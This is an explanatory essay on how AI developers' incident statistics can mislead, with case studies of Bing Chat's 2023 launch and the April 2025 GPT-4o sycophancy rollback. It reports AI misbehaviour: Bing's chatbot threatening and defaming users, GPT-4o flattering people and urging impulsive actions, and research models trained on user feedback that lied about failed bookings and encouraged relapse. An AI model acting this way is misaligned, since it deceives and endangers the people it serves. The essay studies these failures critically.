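# How AI developers report failures to the public, and when their statistics mislead

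## How a failure rate is built, and how a true one can mislead

The AI systems the public uses include chatbots, which reply in text to what a person types, and agents, which also take actions such as running commands or placing orders. A chatbot may fail by inventing a fact or encouraging someone who is thinking of suicide, and an agent may fail by deleting files its user wanted to keep. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could plausibly have caused it. When an incident becomes public, the developer usually publishes an explanation, called an incident statement, as a blog post or report. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) issued such statements between 2023 and 2026, and many included a failure rate, an approval rate or a percentage improvement.

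People use failure rates to decide how much to rely on a system. Trust calibration is how closely that reliance matches the system's reliability, and even an accurate failure rate can make calibration worse.

In an invented case, people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one week, and in some of them the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a person at risk of self-harm. The developer could write that its safety system flagged 0.0005% of the week's conversations. A critic with the same records could write that one in every 125 conversations with people at risk went badly wrong. Both statements are true, but a reader of the first would probably conclude that the problem barely exists, while a reader of the second might want the product withdrawn.

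A developer that chose the first sentence because it is reassuring would be paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". But a developer could also publish the same sentence in good faith, because it had the number of flags to hand. The arithmetic is the same either way, so this section starts there and leaves motives aside.

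### The parts of a rate

The numerator of a failure rate is a count of failures, so whoever does the counting must first decide what a failure is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a paper on sending models the same prompts repeatedly, uses three definitions. The strict one covers only harmful replies, the medium one adds replies in which the model did not refuse, and the broad one adds gibberish as well. The same test log therefore yields three failure rates. The paper then multiplies the chosen rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures a deployed model will produce, so this estimate also depends on the definition.

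The denominator is the number those failures are divided by. If a person sends forty messages in one conversation and gets one dangerous reply, the failure rate is one in forty by message, but one in one by conversation or by user. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, had to choose a denominator when it set out to measure how much content on the site broke its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) divides by views instead of items, because one item may reach a huge audience and another may reach nobody. The resulting figure is the share of what users saw that broke the rules, whereas dividing by items would give the share of what uploaders posted.

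A failure rate also depends on the time window it covers. If one user in 1,000 encounters a failure in a given week, and each week is independent of the last, about one in 20 will encounter a failure within a year. A developer can quote either figure. A long window can also hide a short crisis, since a fault that caused serious problems for three days looks mild when averaged over a quarter.

To tell whether a rate is high, a reader also needs the base rate, which is how often the same thing happens in the whole population or in a fair comparison group. Drug trials build in a comparison by giving some patients a placebo. A developer looking back on an incident has to choose a comparison afterwards, such as last month, the previous model, a rival's product, or what people did before they had chatbots. That choice can change whether the rate looks high.

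A plain count of failures leaves out severity. A rude reply and a reply that encourages suicide each add one to the numerator. Severity weighting counts a failure more heavily the more harm it does.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that makes most of these choices explicit. The analyst has to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which countable event is the harm, and over what period it is counted. The paper's worked example is the number of conversations per year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Most published failure rates would be easier to judge if they specified the same four things.

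### From flagged cases to real failures

Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so developers rely on automatic detectors, which can flag conversations that contain no failure and miss ones that do. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector finds. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other, and its precision can also vary widely by category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories, and its precision ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst.

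Anyone who knows both numbers can correct a raw count of flags:

real failures = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

The number of cases that are both flagged and real equals the number of flagged cases times precision. It also equals the number of real failures times recall. Setting these equal and dividing by recall gives the formula. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this form to estimate how often people get a language model to break its safety rules.

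In the invented week, the detector flagged 500 conversations, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 25%. So 400 of the flags were real failures, and they made up a quarter of all real failures, which puts the total at 1,600. *Identifying chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension through the French national hospital discharge database* uses another method on hospital records, subtracting the false alarms and adding the missed cases, which gives the same total here (500 − 100 + 1,200 = 1,600). Across 100 million conversations, that is one failure in 62,500. But if all 1,600 occurred among the chatbot's 200,000 conversations with people at risk, the rate in those conversations was one in 125.

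The correction works on real data too. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* describes a search for a bowel disorder in the records of 417,997 children in Ottawa. The search flagged 185 children, with 72.4% precision and 89.3% recall. The formula gives 150 cases, the number the original researchers found by checking the records by hand.

Precision is easier to measure than recall. In the invented case, reviewers can measure precision by reading only the 500 flagged conversations. To measure recall, they have to find the 1,200 failures among nearly 100 million conversations that nobody flagged, and if they sampled at random, they would read about 83,000 on average for each failure they found. So a developer may know its precision well but have little idea of its recall, even though the estimated number of failures depends heavily on it. If recall were 10% instead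 of 25%, the same 500 flags would imply 4,000 failures, or one in 50 conversations with people at risk.

Both numbers must also hold for the population being measured. A recall measured on short English conversations may be much too high for long conversations or ones in Thai. Dobi and colleagues guard against this at Pinterest by estimating their labeller's error rates on samples from the same stream of views they are trying to measure.

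Raw flag counts can also make failures look more common than they are. When real failures are very rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. *The First Positive* (2000), a paper on medical testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. With one false positive per 13,000 people tested, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. The invented detector's 80% precision is a demanding assumption because it allows only one false alarm per million conversations. At one per 100,000, there would be about 1,400 flags and a precision of 29%, even though the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

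*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a small but detailed study, shows what very low recall looks like in a working product. It compares the automatic quality check on a company's food and drink ordering agent with a full human reading of the transcripts. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, including wrong items in the cart and trouble with order confirmations. A language model read each conversation and often noted a suspected bug (in 125 of 220 conversations in the current set), but nobody had connected those notes to the check that decided pass or fail. That check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. This is one company's study of its own product, so the exact recall will not carry over to other systems, but they too could surely report zero failures because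 detected problems never reach the pass-or-fail check.

### What a count of zero can show

The correction formula doesn't help when a detector flags nothing, because precision can't be measured without flags and zero divided by any recall is still zero. For this case, statisticians use the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

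Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, give the standard example, in which none of 300 patients has a particular side effect but it might still affect as many as one patient in 100. They add that readers should also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects.

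The rule usually fails for AI systems on that second question, because it assumes that every failure is detected. With a recall of 25%, only a quarter of failures are detected, so the limit rises from 3/n to 12/n, and a clean run of 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 25. With a recall near zero, the rule sets no limit at all. Applied to the ordering agent without adjusting for recall, it would have put the failure rate at no more than about 3 in 100 conversations, even though people found 23 defects in the same batch.

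Veterinary researchers have thought about this for decades, because countries want to certify that their cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review the methods for doing so and say that the simple calculation rests on three assumptions that usually do not hold: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to be infected, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. Similar assumptions fail for chatbots, because detectors miss some failures, some users face far more risk than others, and a company's testers do not talk like the people who get into trouble.

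The trials also have to be independent, and AI test runs often are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers had published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic used the number of challenges as its denominator and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Readers can't simply use those counts as n in 3/n. The paper also notes that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero events. A rate of 0.4% rounds to 0%, but over 100 million conversations it would mean 400,000 failures.

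A clean result on a modest test is still useful evidence about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones, which are often the failures that lead to an incident statement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 test prompts favors a given harm rate over one twice as high. The result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at one in 2,000 as at one in 1,000, which is close to no evidence.

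### Relative change, absolute change and natural frequencies

After an incident, developers like to report improvement. Suppose the invented developer changes its model and failures fall from 1,600 a week to 800. It can announce 50% fewer failures. This is a relative reduction, meaning a fall stated as a share of the earlier rate. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, here eight failures in every million conversations, and four in every 1,000 for people at risk. A reader who sees only "50%" cannot work out either absolute figure. As *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* notes, a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%.

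*Chances and risks in medical risk communication* describes breast cancer screening that lowers deaths from 4 in 200 women to 3 in 200 over twenty years, a relative reduction of 25% but an absolute reduction of 0.5 percentage points. Relative figures can also frighten people. In 1995 the British media and warning letters to doctors reported that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, but *Words or numbers?* recounts that many women stopped taking the pill and that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* objects to relative risks because they don't show people the risk they actually face.

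Percentages bring a further ambiguity. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, point out that a reader told of a 50% increase on a 10% risk may correctly arrive at 15% or wrongly add 50 points and arrive at 60%. Natural frequencies avoid this. They state a risk as a count of people or events out of a stated number, so "3 in 10,000 people" instead of "0.03%", and earlier research generally finds them easier to understand. The format also obliges the writer to name the denominator, because "3 in 10,000" prompts the question "10,000 what?" in a way that "0.03%" does not. Keeping the second number fixed lets readers compare figures directly, as with the invented week before the fix:

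| What someone counts | Divided by | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | All conversations | 5 |
| Real failures | All conversations | 16 |
| Real failures | Conversations with people at risk | 8,000 |

A rate can also improve while the harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's published percentages with estimates of chatbot use to estimate the number of self-harm conversations in the United States. They put the total at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and the number in which the chatbot responded badly at 2.4 million and 4 million. By these estimates, the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number of conversations with bad responses grew about 1.7 times. The estimates are rough, since they assume that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and the researchers rate their own confidence as medium. Readers need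 both the rate and the total, because a company could truthfully report the falling rate and a campaigner could truthfully report the rising total.

### Chosen examples

Cherry-picking is choosing unrepresentative examples or figures, and people do it in ways that make a chatbot look worse or better than it is. Users who share screenshots of a chatbot pick its most shocking replies because dull ones do not spread. The invented chatbot's 1,600 failures in a week would give critics a new example to post every few minutes. The company could publish a few warm, sensible replies from the same week's more than 99 million harmless conversations. Neither selection would show how often the chatbot fails.

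Selection is harder to notice in a company average that covers all conversations, but someone still chose that group. The 200,000 conversations with people at risk are 0.2% of the total, so they could go very badly without noticeably changing the average. Loke and colleagues describe a similar habit in drug trials, where investigators define side effects by several body systems, doses and time periods and then report a single combination, such as the laboratory results for one type of disorder after six months at one dose. They also warn about phrases like "no unexpected adverse effects were seen", and advise readers to give more weight to what such a report left out. Pinterest's method offers a remedy because each day's sample supports separate rates by country, section of the site and age of content, which could reveal a problem confined to one of them.

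A single example does have evidential value. If someone else can reproduce it, it proves that the system can fail in that way. On that question, Kaur argues, a clean test has almost nothing to offer, because a system capable of a very rare failure will pass nearly as often as one that is incapable of it. A developer that replies to a reproduced failure by citing a low average has therefore changed the subject. The critic who treats the screenshot as typical has made the opposite mistake, since one case gives no denominator. (A screenshot that nobody can reproduce is weaker evidence again, as people can edit images.)

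### Incident databases

Several groups outside the AI developers collect reports of incidents. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the Database held 1,460 incidents and the Monitor held 9,218.

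A failure reaches either database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that an AI system was involved, and records it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. A US chatbot that produces something outrageous and goes viral will easily meet these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

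Journalists favoured drama long before AI. Farmer and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis of print media that found tobacco received 23% of the space its share of deaths would warrant, while illegal drugs received 1,740%.

A rising count of incidents might therefore mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that more reporters are writing about them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing distortions. Public attention brings in more reports, but individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper's guess is that under-reporting is by far the larger effect. The number of articles attached to an incident is also not a good guide to public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that it often depended on one prolific volunteer, and one such volunteer described stopping when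 the articles became repetitive or time ran out.

A failure count also depends on what is treated as one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found a count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that were not single events. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The OECD monitor can count the same story more than once, because it groups articles in four-day windows and a story that returns to the news a month later can enter as a new incident.

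Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides counts by estimates of use, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate a surge of attention from a surge of harm. Companies' own counts need similar care, because a firm that invests in detection will find more failures. If the invented developer doubled its recall to 50%, its confirmed failures would rise from 400 to 800 in a week when the chatbot had not changed.

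Drug regulators, who have collected voluntary reports of side effects for far longer, do not try to turn them into rates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the guidance advises against using such reports to state how common a side effect is. For a side effect first found after a drug went on sale, the guidance tells companies to use the number of patients in their trials and the rule of three instead.

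## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: approval ratings that missed bad behaviour

Like drug regulators, chatbot developers collect voluntary reports, mostly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. They sometimes quote the share of thumbs up as an approval rating. Microsoft quoted one in February 2023, while testers were publishing threats and insults from its new chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT largely because the users who tried it liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

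### Bing's first week

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft gradually admitted people from a waiting list, and some soon shared screenshots of hostile replies from the chatbot.

Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien had a long conversation with the chatbot about its past mistakes. The AP report, which ran as NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, describes replies that denied the mistakes, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and said there was evidence tying him to a 1990s murder. *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose chatted with it for two hours on 14 February. Its messages gave its name as Sydney (a Microsoft codename), declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) quotes Roose as feeling "deeply unsettled"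 and "even frightened" afterwards. His column, which also ran as The Irish Times' *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), adds that other testers had argued with the chatbot or been threatened by it.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, published on 15 February, began by reporting mostly positive feedback, "with 71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a 'thumbs up'". Further down, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". It explained that long sessions confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. Microsoft added that this mirroring took "a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it".

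The post did not mention threats, insults or declarations of love. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP it was "disingenuous" to present the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest harming others.

### What the 71% counted

Microsoft did not define its 71% approval figure for Bing Chat. Taken literally, it means that 71% of testers clicked thumbs up, which would require an unusually large share of them to use the rating buttons. More likely, 71% of the ratings were positive. Either way, the figure excludes answers that nobody rated.

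The 71% approval rating may also have left out the chatbot. The post discussed search answers and chat under separate headings and gave the 71% for answers. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* repeated the number as the share of testers who gave a thumbs up to "the new search and answers capabilities", just after listing chat as a different feature. So the rating probably measured approval of a part of the product that few people were complaining about.

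Journalists left out these limits. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) wrote "71% Of Searchers" in its headline, and Knight, in *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*, wrote "71 percent of users". A reader of either could reasonably have concluded that seven in ten people who had tried the new Bing approved of it, including its chat feature.

Even an approval rating for chat alone would not have revealed the problem. Suppose testers rated a million replies and approved of 71% of them, and one in 10,000 replies was a threat that got a thumbs down. Removing those 100 threats would raise approval only to 71.007%. Microsoft listed out-of-date sports scores among Bing's weaknesses, and a thumbs down for one of those lowers the rating as much as a thumbs down for a threat.

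Users might not give a thumbs down to a chatbot that threatens them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, called his encounter with Sydney "the most surprising and mind-blowing" experience he had had with a computer. A user who feels that way may well click thumbs up on a conversation that Microsoft would want to prevent.

### Fifteen questions, and the limits that followed

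The AP also disputed the 15-question threshold. It found Bing responding defensively after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes.

Within days Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations were at risk, because its threshold is higher than the one in the first post. If "messages" includes both sides, 50 messages are 25 questions, so the figure leaves out conversations with 15 to 24 questions, which were within the range Microsoft had called troublesome.

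These long conversations could also have involved more than 1% of testers, even if they made up only 1% of conversations. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of running that long, a tester who holds 20 has an 18% chance of having at least one. Microsoft may still have been right that most testers would never encounter the problem. But it had given more than a million people access by 22 February, so its claim would have been true even if 400,000 of them had encountered it.

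Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports the first increase, to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, with 100 per day planned. Microsoft later raised the session limit from 15 turns to 20 and the daily limit from 150 to 200, according to its Bing blog. The limits were a sensible response because Microsoft believed long sessions caused the trouble. But it justified the early limits with figures on how long people chat, and did not publish how often chats turned hostile before or after.

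Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, came closest to giving a rate. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) quotes him calling the cases "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. He seems to have counted only the cases that had become public, and he compared them with everyone who had access, whether or not they had ever had a long chat. Like an incident database, such a count includes a hostile conversation only if the user publishes it. In *The New Bing and Edge*, Mehdi later reported more than 45 million chats in the first month, at roughly three per session, which implies about 15 million sessions. If one session in 10,000 had turned hostile, there would have been 1,500 hostile sessions, and the public might have seen only a handful of them.

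Microsoft's main defence was that only public use could have exposed the problem. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This defence has some merit, since a company can't test every two-hour conversation in advance, and Microsoft was testing with a limited group when it found the fault. But Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, describes a post on Microsoft's own support forum from 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. A user in India had pasted in replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including the words in the article's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft did confirm that it had been testing an earlier Sydney in India since late 2020. If they were authentic, Microsoft had a warning from a user before the launch, even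 if Scott was right about the lab. A forum post like this would not have shown up in an approval rating, so someone had to read it and pass it on.

### BlenderBot 3: checking the users' flags

Microsoft never released the data behind its 71% figure. Meta released such data for an earlier chatbot, and they show how much users' ratings can differ from what independent readers find.

Meta opened a public demonstration of BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. Meyer (2022) reports that the chatbot was soon repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, added a note to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" to see, but argued that public demonstrations were necessary for progress. She also reported that 25% of participants had given feedback on 260,000 bot messages, flagging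 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

Meta's disclosure was better than Microsoft's because it gave a denominator and the share of people who had provided feedback. Users flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies, or about 290. Yet Meta also treated the flags as a count of failures. In the original text of its post, Meta gave an earlier figure of 0.16% and wrote of "narrowing the gap to an ideal 0.0 percent", but a flag rate of zero is ideal only if users flag every bad reply.

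User feedback understated how often Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 behaved badly. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 2.8 million of the bot's messages from August to November 2022. Only 31% of users ever clicked thumbs up or down, and they did so on fewer than one message in 20. Three paid raters then judged each message in a sample, and the majority view was taken. Users had flagged 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while the raters judged 1.1% inappropriate and 16.9% bad for one reason or another.

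The raters also judged that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good. If the raters were right, users' flags had a precision of at most 54% and, by the formula for correcting flag counts, a recall of at most about 5%. So users missed at least about 19 inappropriate replies for every one they flagged.

Xu and colleagues also split the conversations by how often Meta's safety classifier had flagged messages in them. About 30% of users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, and the researchers called these users "adversarial".

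| Bot messages counted as inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Judged so by independent raters | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The bot behaved about four times worse in the adversarial conversations, but users' flags hardly changed. Judging by flags alone, the two groups of conversations would have seemed equally safe. People who goad a chatbot into saying something offensive may not be inclined to report it when it does.

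The thumbs ratings could also make the bot look worse than it was. About half of them were positive, so an approval rating like Microsoft's would have been around 50%, whereas the independent raters judged 83% of the bot's messages good. An approval rating covers only the replies that users chose to rate, so without a sample of the rest, there is no way to know whether it is too high or too low.

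### GPT-4o: from rollout to rollback

Microsoft quoted Bing Chat's approval rating after releasing the chatbot, whereas user approval influenced both GPT-4o's training and OpenAI's decision to release it.

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version over 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost at once about sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

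By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small group of users who hadn't chosen it and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. One candidate, known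 internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

HH then went to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of that team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was over the top. OpenAI still released HH after the check.

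### How approval can rise with the fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

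A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so training pushes the model towards flattery in similar conversations and its approval rating goes up.

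In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who specialises in this kind of training, suspects that OpenAI had built a model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs up. People click thumbs down out of frustration, but a thumbs up may come disproportionately from people the chatbot has just pleased. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also rates the reply. A paid rater who did not write the prompt has no reason to be flattered by the reply.

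The A/B test could not correct this because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI says the measures in those tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training has pushed a model towards replies that earn a thumbs up, a test that uses those ratings will show an improvement.

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had demonstrated the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, and the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they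 wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treated nearly everyone else properly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The experiments show that a model can harm a small group while a company's averages still look good, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the simulated users were language models with instructions about what to like.

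Some evidence also comes from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by an Anthropic researcher, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated. It checked for three risks: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, the user was handing moral judgements to the chatbot, or the chatbot was making personal decisions for the user. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

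Ratings were, however, well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and there were signs of regret, for instance after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. They were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It makes sense that people would give low ratings to mistakes only when they notice them, and high ratings otherwise. If so, approval ratings are least useful for detecting failures in which the chatbot convinces the user of something false.

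This evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, and found that using it to select replies did not much change the share of risky ones. So a bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need not carry over into a finished model if other training signals outweigh it. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that the April update had weakened those other signals.

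### OpenAI's two posts

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". In it, OpenAI promises better training, more testing with users before release and a choice of personalities. The post doesn't mention the tests the update had passed or the employees who had doubts. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin".

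The second post is much more forthcoming. OpenAI explained that its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good", and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on those impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now wrote that "this was the wrong call". It had said in the first post that sycophancy could be uncomfortable and distressing. It now added that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, with possible risks to mental health.

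OpenAI had written that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In reporting published later that year, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Perhaps nobody entered the concern in the formal review, in which case both accounts are accurate, but a reader of OpenAI's post would probably picture a vaguer warning than the one those employees described.

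Both posts told users that they had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, but Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It was more balanced than the worst version, but many users would have taken the description to mean that the problem was over.

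Commentators disagreed about how harshly to judge OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was "delighted" with the second post and compared it to a good engineering report after a service outage, though he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Lambert wrote that OpenAI had handled the response very well. He rejected a theory, apparently common among respected AI researchers, that the company had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because people objected. He saw it as a simple error in training and evaluation, made when hundreds of measurements conflicted with a few people's impressions. His essay adds that the new model may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B results were accurate, and OpenAI's mistake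 was to ignore the exceptions because the average was good.

Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better replies. If so, any company that trains on approval is vulnerable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. They also report that by April the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team, which casts some doubt on Lambert's view that the people who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about retention. This suggests that a version which brought people back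 had an advantage when the company made its choice, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted flattery.

### The missing count

Neither post includes figures for how many people received sycophantic replies, how many conversations went badly or how much more often the new version flattered people than the old one. OpenAI also did not publish the approval figures that had persuaded it to launch. In the first post, it mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but only to argue that a single default personality can't suit everyone. That number is an upper bound on how many people were exposed in a week, and it includes people who asked for something like a recipe and noticed no problem.

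Part of the reason may be that OpenAI did not know. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It published estimates of users in distress later that year. Flattery is also harder to count than crashes, because someone has to decide when encouragement becomes sycophancy.

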